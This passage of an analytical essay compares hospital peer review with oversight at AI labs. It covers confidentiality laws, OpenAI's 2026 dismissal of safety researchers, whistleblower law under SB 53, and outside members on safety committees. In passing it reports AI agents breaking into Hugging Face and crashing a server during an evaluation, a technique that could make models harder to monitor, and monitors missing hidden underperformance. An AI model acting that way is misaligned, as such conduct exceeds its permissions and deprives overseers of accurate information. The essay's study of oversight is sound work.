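Fear of lawsuits is only one reason reviewers hold back. Scheutzow notes that legal protection can probably do little about lost referrals and other informal retaliation by colleagues. Reviews were already confidential at two of the veterans' hospitals that GAO audited, but reviewers there seem to have held back until committees made the reviews anonymous.

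### The argument for repeal

Benson and colleagues would abolish immunity, privilege and confidentiality. They argue that secrecy protects both malicious reviews and lenient ones. The target of a malicious review knows that it happened and has a reason to fight it, but when a committee wrongly clears a friend, nobody outside the committee may ever find out.

Benson and colleagues expect lawsuits from both sides to push hospitals towards the right decision. Injured patients could sue a hospital that kept a dangerous surgeon, and a good surgeon could sue a hospital for removing them. Scheutzow would let patients sue over a hospital's choice of doctors but keep reviewers immune from lawsuits by the doctors they discipline. Benson and colleagues object that this would encourage hospitals to punish too readily.

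Suppose lawsuits cost a hospital $5 million if it keeps a dangerous surgeon and $2 million if it removes a safe one. If the hospital thinks a surgeon has a 20% chance of being dangerous, keeping the surgeon has an expected cost of $1 million (0.2 × $5 million), and removal has an expected cost of $1.6 million (0.8 × $2 million). The hospital would save money by keeping the surgeon unless the chance of danger rose above about 29%. But if the surgeon could not sue, removal would have no legal cost, and the hospital would have a financial reason to remove anyone who had even a 1% chance of being dangerous. The calculation assumes that courts can tell good surgeons from bad ones, which is doubtful given how often expert reviewers disagree.

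Benson and colleagues answer the objection that nobody would serve as a reviewer without immunity. They reply that doctors reviewed one another before these laws existed and that hospitals could insure reviewers. They would also welcome paid outsiders to replace insiders who quit. They concede that litigation would increase and that they can't prove secrecy is the main reason hospitals report so few doctors.

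Secrecy makes the question hard to study. In 2002 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tried to find out, on the government's behalf, whether hospitals and health plans were reporting disciplinary actions as the law required. It abandoned the study because the selected organisations would not open their records, even when offered amnesty for any violations.

Moore and colleagues, who have worked in peer review themselves, think that legal critics rely too heavily on cases that reach court, which tend to be the worst breakdowns. A reviewer who unconsciously gives a friend the benefit of the doubt seldom causes a lawsuit, so changing the rules about lawsuits may not change that reviewer's behaviour. They suggest designing a process that is less open to bias, instead of continuing to tell reviewers to be fair.

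### Comparing states with stronger and weaker protection

If legal protection makes reviewers more willing to act, hospitals in states with more protection should discipline more doctors. Scheutzow tested this in a study for which the University of Washington did statistical work. The study graded each state's laws on immunity, privilege and confidentiality, and its penalties for hospitals that failed to report disciplinary actions. It compared these grades with five years of hospital reports to the National Practitioner Data Bank, allowing for other differences that might affect reporting. It excluded 1,266 hospitals, including long-term, specialty and federal ones. The data included 3,328 reported actions, and more than four-fifths of those with a recorded length were permanent or indefinite.

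| State law | Hospitals' reports to the data bank |
|---|---|
| Stronger immunity and privilege | Fewer |
| Stronger confidentiality | No effect |
| Substantial penalties for failing to report | More |

These results count against the claim that more protection leads to more discipline. They are weaker evidence about candour, because the study measured reports, not what reviewers said to one another. Scheutzow acknowledges that a low number of reports can also be a sign of good peer review. For example, reviewers in a state with strong protection might find 100 problems, settle 90 through retraining and report 10, while reviewers in a state with no protection might find 40, settle 20 and report 20. The second state would report more doctors even though its reviewers found fewer problems. Scheutzow thought this was unlikely to explain the real pattern, because hospitals reported so few doctors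 relative to other signs of poor care, such as malpractice cases.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Federal immunity already applied in every state, so the study could measure only the effect of additional state protection. States may also have passed stronger laws because their doctors were already reluctant to judge one another.

The result on penalties is based on only three states, which appear to be California, New Jersey and West Virginia. New Jersey and West Virginia were also two of the three states that the study classed as having no privilege, so their high reporting could come from the penalties, the lack of privilege or something else they had in common.

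Benson and colleagues treat the study as support for repeal. The study found no effect from confidentiality laws, which they attribute to secrecy already being high everywhere. If so, the study never observed the open system they propose. The finding on penalties is more useful to them, because it suggests that hospitals report more when they face penalties for not reporting.

### Florida opens its records

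Florida came closer to testing an open system. In November 2004, 81% of voters approved Amendment 7, which gave patients a right to records "relating to any adverse medical incident". The right covers peer review records and incidents involving other patients, though the hospital must remove those patients' names. The next year, state legislators tried to narrow the right, for example by limiting it to final reports and to cases similar to the patient's own. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the main restrictions in *Florida Hospital Waterman, Inc. v. Buster* (2008). It also applied the amendment to records that predated it, so doctors who had spoken expecting secrecy lost it.

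*The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (Barach, 2005) describes the legislation's effects as immediate and harmful. Barach, then associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami's medical school, wrote that staff were reporting fewer incidents and that hospitals had stopped holding case conferences or made them bland. Many hospitals presented fictitious data, and some told doctors and nurses not to discuss an error with one another unless a lawyer was present. Many teaching hospitals kept students out of meetings about errors.

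This is what we would expect if the argument for secrecy is right. But Barach gives no numbers, describes some of the evidence as anecdotal, and was writing only a year after the vote. On the day of the vote, Floridians also approved an amendment to take away the licence of any doctor with three findings of malpractice. Doctors might have kept quiet because of that rule even if their review records had stayed secret. A count of incident reports before and after the vote, in Florida and in similar states, would be much better evidence.

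Arnold examined whether Florida hospitals tried to regain the secrecy they had lost under the amendment. The 2005 federal Act seemed to offer a way to do this through patient safety organisations, and Dunberg later proposed it in *Just What the Doctor Ordered* as a remedy for the amendment's effects. The Florida Hospital Association's own organisation charged members only $35 a bed, or $10,500 for a 300-bed hospital. The association and law firms had promoted the idea, but Arnold found that Florida hospitals did not use patient safety organisations much more than hospitals in other states did.

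One explanation is that losing secrecy troubled hospitals less than they said. Arnold suspects that the organisations themselves had flaws. Hospitals also had the simpler option of holding the same discussions and writing less down. That would keep reviewers candid in the room but leave the next committee little to learn from, as with the undocumented conversations that GAO found at veterans' hospitals.

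Federal protection also proved unreliable. A Florida appeals court held that the 2005 Act overrode the amendment because a hospital could not obey both (JD Supra, *Amendment 7 Stands Its Ground*). The Florida Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (2017, Justia), and the U.S. Supreme Court left the reversal in place (Baker Donelson, *Peer Review Not Protected*). A reviewer deciding whether to speak frankly in a meeting could not have foreseen these rulings.

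### Protecting the speaker without hiding the finding

Immunity from damages would do little to make an AI lab's reviewers more candid. The engineers who built a model are unlikely to sue a committee for delaying it. Reviewers have more to fear from their employer, which controls their pay, promotion and access to models.

A lab can ask its lawyers to run a safety investigation. In the United States, attorney–client privilege can then keep what employees tell the lawyers out of court. But the privilege normally belongs to the company, so it doesn't protect employees from leadership, which can use an employee's admission against her, disclose it to outsiders, or keep the whole investigation secret.

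When labs must report incidents confidentially to a government, the public may not see the reports, but leadership can't legally keep the incidents from the regulator. California's law on frontier AI requires labs to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and obliges officials to protect confidential information.

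Labs could also share reports through an outside body modelled on patient safety organisations. It would collect accounts of failures from several companies, remove names and circulate the lessons. Removing names can hide where an error happened among thousands of hospitals, but often not among a handful of leading labs. Even with names removed, readers would immediately recognise OpenAI from a report that an AI agent had broken into a company that hosts AI models. The labs might therefore insist on a rule against using shared reports in court. Such a rule should cover only what a lab writes for the shared body, as the 2005 Act does, so that a lab can't hide its original test results by sending the body a copy.

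The most useful rule inside a lab would protect what a person tells the committee but still require the committee to report what it learns. Suppose an engineer admits that she turned off a monitor to finish a safety test on time. The lab could promise not to discipline her for the admission and omit her name from the committee's report. The board would still learn that the monitor was off and that the test has to be run again, and leadership could not cite her confidentiality to justify withholding the result. In a team of five, though, everyone may know who turned off the monitor, so omitting her name would not protect her from a manager who wanted to punish her.

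## Can AI lab staff report unwelcome findings without losing their jobs?

California law protects safety staff at AI labs who tell certain government bodies or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but not those who take the same information to a journalist or a private safety group. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contacts with outside groups. Outsiders still can't tell whether the company was punishing critics or enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule.

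### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and both had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

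OpenAI has accused three safety researchers it fired of violating its rules on sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The three published an open letter on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

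Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident and had made Korbak its technical contact. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing the rules for it while he worked on it. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

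The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI could have objected to something specific Korbak told METR, or to how he sent it, without objecting to his views. But outside investigators depend on staff to tell them where to look, so a rule about how employees talk to them also affects what they find.

Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is accurate, dismissing her would teach other employees to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

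Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

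According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company reportedly suspected a leak of model designs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

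A company has reason to worry about disappearing messages because it can't check what its employees sent. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, and nobody can tell from a deleted message what it said. OpenAI also already knew Redwood, having given it and METR six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

OpenAI had other grounds for concern about leaks. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. On 1 September The Information had also published an article about a secret technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. The researchers deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo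 meant for the board, and say OpenAI never put that accusation to them.

### What happened after the letter

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. None of the three oversight bodies they wrote to, including the Safety and Security Committee, appears to have replied publicly.

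OpenAI answered some of the requests on 9 October. It agreed that keeping models monitorable would take an industry-wide commitment, including its own, and announced that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR was one of the four organisations in the pilot that OpenAI described in November. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not.

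On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and with whom, why this was a reason to dismiss them, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

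A letter like this can't compel a company to answer. California's Attorney General has more power over OpenAI and subpoenaed it around the time of the dismissals. But that inquiry concerns cybersecurity incidents and the risks of OpenAI's models, so it may never cover why the three lost their jobs.

### Would a fair process have looked different?

Hospital peer review is easy to abuse when the accuser is also the judge, the rules are vague, the accused can't see the evidence, and there is no outside appeal. OpenAI's handling of the dismissals seems to have met at least some of these conditions.

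OpenAI investigated its own employees and decided the outcome. It has not named the people who ran the investigation or said whether they were independent of the executives involved. According to Korbak, its head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then walked him out.

The two sides disagree most about the rules. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies", while the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Comparing the written policy on the date of each message with what other employees were doing would settle this, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison. If dozens of people on the Hugging Face investigation used disappearing messages and only three lost their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain how it chose them. If nobody else used them, the company's account would look much stronger.

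The researchers also seem to have seen little of the evidence. Korbak was given a reason only in conversation, and all three learned of the alleged memo through rumour. OpenAI may have shown them more than they describe, and it has good reasons not to publish the details. Privacy law limits what an employer can disclose about former staff, and describing a leak in detail could reveal the same information again.

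Neither side has described an appeal. American hospitals must offer a hearing to a doctor who may lose clinical privileges, but a private employer in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason. The researchers turned to the safety committees instead, but no published document gives those committees the power to reinstate an employee.

A company could follow the same steps to remove a leaker or a critic, so the process doesn't show which happened here. An outside investigator with access to the messages and policies could probably find out within weeks. The date the inquiry began would be especially informative. If it began when The Information published its article, it would look like an ordinary search for a leak, but it would be more suspicious if it began soon after the researchers objected to an executive's decision.

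### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI released former staff from the promise. It later told senators that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

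In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. An agreed independent organisation might have prevented much of the 2026 dispute, because employees would have known which outsiders they could talk to.

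Leopold Aschenbrenner's case resembles the recent dismissals more closely. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He says he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for going to the board, then searched for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a document that contained nothing secret.

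As thezvi stresses, this is one side's account. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed the employee over the concerns he raised. In both years, though, the company dismissed safety researchers for mishandling information and did not publish its evidence. The two episodes could reflect a habit of retaliation, or they could have happened because safety researchers handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

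### The resignations of 2026, and whether to stay

Other staff left by choice. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

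Robinson also argued that OpenAI's safety work lacked redundancy, meaning backup checks that catch a problem when one person or test misses it. Warnings need redundancy too, because if only one employee knows about a fault in a test and she is afraid to speak, the safety committee won't hear about it.

On 8 October, the day the three researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. People who leave no longer depend on the company for pay. If enough of them go, leadership may find it harder to recruit or to present the company as careful.

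An employee who resigns can usually give only one warning. Former employees can't see new test results, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. The lab may replace them with people who accept more risk, and its safety committee would then hear fewer objections. Korbak and others urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", which is far easier to do from inside. Staying makes most sense for someone who still sees the evidence and can get it to a person with power. An employee whom leadership has cut off from the evidence and from anyone with power loses little influence by leaving.

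### Which reports does the law protect?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI labs since January 2026. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include someone on an evaluation team but not a contractor, and it might not include an engineer who builds models and happens to notice a danger.

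SB 53 protects employees who report a concern only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who knows only that a monitor misses most cases of hidden underperformance would have to guess whether the danger is specific and substantial enough.

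California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but only for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a law or regulation. Releasing a risky model is often legal. The two laws also differ slightly in which recipients they cover:

| Whom the employee tells | SB 53 | General whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Protected | Protected |
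| California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| Another state or local agency | Not listed | Protected |
| A private safety group, such as METR or Redwood Research | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

The three researchers would probably count as safety employees under SB 53. But neither law would protect them if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told outside safety groups, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes. Bullock added that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, although this doesn't mean that OpenAI was right to dismiss anyone.

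There is a reasonable case for protecting only disclosures to public officials. Officials have a duty to act on what they learn and must follow confidentiality rules, while anyone can set up a private safety group. If every disclosure to such a group were legal, an employee could pass a model's design to one with poor security, and a rival or a foreign government could steal it. But private groups employ many of the people best able to judge whether a technical warning is serious. Lawmakers could protect disclosures to a short list of approved organisations that had agreed to security rules, which is close to what the "right to warn" letter proposed.

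SB 53 may also fail to protect OpenAI staff who report a problem to the company's most powerful safety committee. Inside the company, the law protects reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to another safety employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which can halt a release, but he is not an employee or a director of the company that employs the staff. A court might decide that his committee's powers give him enough authority. Until one does, an engineer who writes to him can't be sure that the law protects her, so she would be safer if she also told her manager or the Attorney General.

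An employee who sues under SB 53 has an easier task than most doctors who challenge a peer review. She must show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A doctor must instead overcome the federal peer review law's presumption that the hospital acted properly.

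The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, at labs in every state. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. As introduced, the bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not reports to private safety groups.

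### Where internal reports go

SB 53 requires large AI developers to let safety employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee each month on any investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

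This gives staff a way to reach the board that leadership can't legally block, but it can be slow. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. A company could follow the quarterly rule and still not show its directors a warning about such a model until after the release. Quarterly is only the minimum, so a lab could send any report about a model awaiting release to the board's safety committee within a day.

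Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that officer also helps approve releases, the policy called for a way to send complaints about the officer's conduct to directors. In the same policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

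OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers staff to a separate policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate reported breaches. The framework does not name who receives the reports. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI to describe its reporting channels "and to whom those channels report". If an anonymous report about a rushed test goes to the executive who set the deadline, that executive could ignore it or guess who wrote it.

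A warning can also reach the right people and have no effect. The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, write that months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If this account is correct, a better hotline would not have helped, because the executives who heard the warning also wanted to meet the deadline. Sending a copy of the warning to the board's committee might have helped.

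### Deterrence without dismissal

A lab can discourage criticism without dismissing anyone, for example by threatening to take away staff equity. The best evidence is OpenAI's exit agreements, which put this threat in writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign one even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Some people who did sign may have had nothing critical to say, so the number of signatures would not show how many people the agreements silenced.

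OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity removes only part of the financial pressure on employees to stay silent. An employee who loses her job normally loses any shares she has not yet earned. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell except in sales the company arranges. In 2024, senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from those sales, but OpenAI only repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

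Visa rules can create similar pressure to stay silent. A foreign worker on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave the country. A researcher with children in an American school might reasonably stay silent about a problem that a citizen would report. This argument is based on the visa rules, not on testimony or data from AI labs.

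The evidence is mixed on how dismissal affects a researcher's career. Few companies train frontier models, and a researcher dismissed for mishandling secrets might expect all of them to be wary, but skilled researchers are scarce. After OpenAI dismissed them in 2024, Izmailov worked at Anthropic and Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm. Less prominent employees may have fewer options.

Some former OpenAI employees have also described a general fear of speaking out. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at the company who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024). Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. All of them had left OpenAI on bad terms, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier",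 so staff could disagree openly on at least some questions, though signing with hundreds of others is safer than reporting a failed test alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that five employees know about a serious problem and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If fear after a well-publicised dismissal halves each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If only one employee knows, the chance of a report falls from 30% to 15%. A lab can therefore reduce some of the effects of fear by having several people, preferably under different managers, see each important result.

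## Do outside members make a committee more independent?

Outsiders usually risk less than employees do when they disagree with leadership, because most of their income comes from elsewhere. Studies of company boards suggest that this makes them more willing to act against a failing chief executive, but less so if they joined the board after the chief executive took charge. Outsiders also tend to know less than employees about what is happening inside the company. AI labs have brought in outsiders as directors on a committee and as evaluators who work inside the company temporarily. Neither group is known to have had both full information and secure power.

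### Hospitals that send cases elsewhere

Sunrise Hospital in Las Vegas normally reviews cases itself first. According to *When should case be sent for external peer review?*, it sends cases to doctors elsewhere when its own reviewers can't reach a conclusion or see a pattern in one doctor's cases, or when it has too few specialists in the field. In one case, a child's heart stopped after a specialist prescribed a heart drug. The hospital's other paediatric intensive-care doctors lacked the specialist's cardiac training and refused to review the case because they were too close to their colleague. The outside reviewer had the right expertise and wasn't close to the specialist.

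Skip Freedman, whose employer sells external reviews, describes two conflicts that an outsider avoids. Partners in the same practice share income and must keep working together, which makes honest criticism hard. A competitor would gain if the doctor under review left. Freedman says that a competitor who worries about looking biased may decline to take part, or approve the care without examining it properly. Rivalry can therefore lead to leniency as well as to attacks like the one Timothy Patrick suffered in Oregon.

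Hospitals have reasons to review cases internally, since their own doctors do it for free and an outside verdict is harder to influence. A hospital that does send a case out still chooses the reviewer. Freedman warns that it may pick someone at a larger hospital who depends on referrals from the smaller hospital's doctors and would hesitate to criticise them.

There is little evidence that outside reviewers are more accurate. Most of the reviewers in the study by Forster and colleagues worked in a different country from the hospitals, and they still disagreed widely. Sending a case to outsiders can remove loyalty from the review, but a single outsider's opinion may be as unreliable as anyone else's.

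Some hospitals keep peer review in-house but mix the specialties, so that surgeons are not judged only by other surgeons. Edwards (2010), in *Clinical Peer Review Program Self-Evaluation for US Hospitals*, surveyed doctors in management at 330 hospitals, and 42% said this was their normal practice. Those doctors tended to rate their peer review as doing more for the quality of care than the other doctors rated theirs. But the difference disappeared once Edwards controlled for each hospital's score on a checklist of good review practices.

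The survey measured perceived quality by asking respondents how likely it was that their own hospital's peer review made a real difference, and only about a quarter of the eligible people replied. Edwards, a consultant to hospitals, had designed the checklist. Controlling for the checklist score may also have hidden a benefit of mixed committees. Edwards accepts that they might improve reviewers' participation and make the process more standard. If the checklist gives credit for those improvements, the analysis would attribute the gain to the checklist score rather than to the mixed committees.

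The doctors on these committees also worked at the same hospital, so the survey covered members from outside a specialty, not from outside the employer. An AI lab would make a similar change by adding a company lawyer to a group of engineers.

### Independent directors on company boards

Researchers have studied outsiders on company boards much more thoroughly than outsiders on AI labs' safety committees. An independent director is, roughly, one who is not an employee and has no significant business with the company. Weisbach (1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than insider boards to replace the chief executive after poor results. However, Bhagat and Black (2002) found no sign that large American companies with more independent boards did better in the long run. These findings are compatible, because dismissing a chief executive is rare and outsiders may be worse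 at the parts of the job that require detailed knowledge of the business.

An audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, is probably the nearest corporate equivalent of a safety committee. Klein (2002) looked for accounting adjustments that a company's ordinary business could not explain, a possible sign that managers are manipulating profits. She found more of this where outsiders were a minority on the audit committee, but no clear further gain from having only outsiders.

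American law has since required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors. It also puts these committees in charge of hiring the outside auditor and lets them pay for their own advisers with company money, so they don't have to rely on management for financial information.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether it matters when a director joined. They measured "co-option", the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office. Suppose a ten-member board consists of the chief executive and nine independent directors, seven of whom joined after the chief executive took office. By the usual measure, the board is 90% independent. Its co-option is 70%, and only 20% of its members are independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office.

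As co-option rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay also rose, without becoming more closely tied to results. The share of directors who were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office was a better predictor of how well the board monitored the chief executive than the usual measure of independence.

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still be loyal to the chief executive. She may be grateful for the seat or want to keep it. She may sincerely agree with him because he favoured candidates who already shared his views, or they may have a lot in common. Hwang and Kim (2009) checked the boards of very large American companies for social links between directors and the chief executive, such as the same university, military service or home region. By the conventional definition, 87% of the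 boards were independent. Only 62% were still independent once these links counted, and those boards paid their chief executives less.

### One outsider among insiders

Research ethics boards approve studies that involve human subjects. US rules require each board to have at least five members, including at least one with no other tie to the institution. Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings of such boards at American medical centres and found that these community members played a smaller part in reviews than their colleagues did. Many community members are also not scientists, and their lack of technical training may explain this better than their outsider status.

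A lone outsider is also easy to outvote. The table below uses invented numbers for a committee of five that decides by majority. In it, each employee votes to stop a dangerous model 40% of the time and each outsider 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Outsiders among the five members | Chance that the committee votes to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 77% |
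| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |

The all-outsider committee looks best only because the table assumes that every committee hears about the danger, but employees often hear of problems first. If a committee with two employees learned of 70% of serious problems and an all-outsider committee learned of 40%, the mixed committee would stop 54% of dangerous releases (0.77 × 0.7) and the all-outsider committee would stop 38% (0.94 × 0.4). The calculation leaves out persuasion, which could give even one well-informed outsider more influence than a single vote.

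### When outsiders at technology companies objected

OpenAI's board had extensive formal power when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave few details.

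More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Some were loyal to Altman, and many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, so the case is not an example of a committee trying to stop a dangerous model. It does show that a board's decision can be reversed if the staff and the main investor refuse to accept it. Toner has also said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from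 Twitter, so its power to dismiss the chief executive had not ensured that it received even basic information.

Google's outside council on AI had far less power. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and gave it only an advisory role. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before the members had met or had a chance to object to anything. Dropping them embarrassed Google but did it little other harm.

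Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that influenced the company for a time. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a trial of Taser-equipped drones for police. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Smith paused the project within days.

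Axon's advisers could not forbid the project. They could embarrass the company by resigning, but that meant giving up any say over its next product.

### The outsiders on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's current committee can halt a release, which neither Google's council nor Axon's board could do. Its members appear to be Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Paul Nakasone and Paul Christiano. D'Angelo was on the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019, and the other four joined later, so the committee's co-option is 80% by Coles and colleagues' measure. That measure doesn't cover who picked the members or how they vote. The committee has twice asked for a delay.

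The wider board has more obvious conflicts. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY in July 2026. Both also joined the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain points out that their firms are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Neither man is known to sit on the Safety and Security Committee, but the nonprofit's board can probably overrule it.

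Altman is the only director who works in OpenAI's management, so on a narrow definition nearly all the others are independent. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgement, such as running a company that is an OpenAI customer or holding investments in the sector.

Serving on both boards creates a conflict even for a director with no such ties. A company director may consider shareholders' returns on most questions but must consider only the mission on safety. A director might approve a revenue plan that depends on an autumn launch, then a month later have to decide for the nonprofit whether to support the committee in delaying that launch.

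The committee also depends heavily on what the company tells it, since its members are part-time and have no known staff of their own. They could have missed what happened in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of its evaluations but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed its hacking tests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about this at the time, and part-time members would have been unlikely to find out on their own.

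Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If other directors agree, they may not think of hiring safety analysts for the nonprofit.

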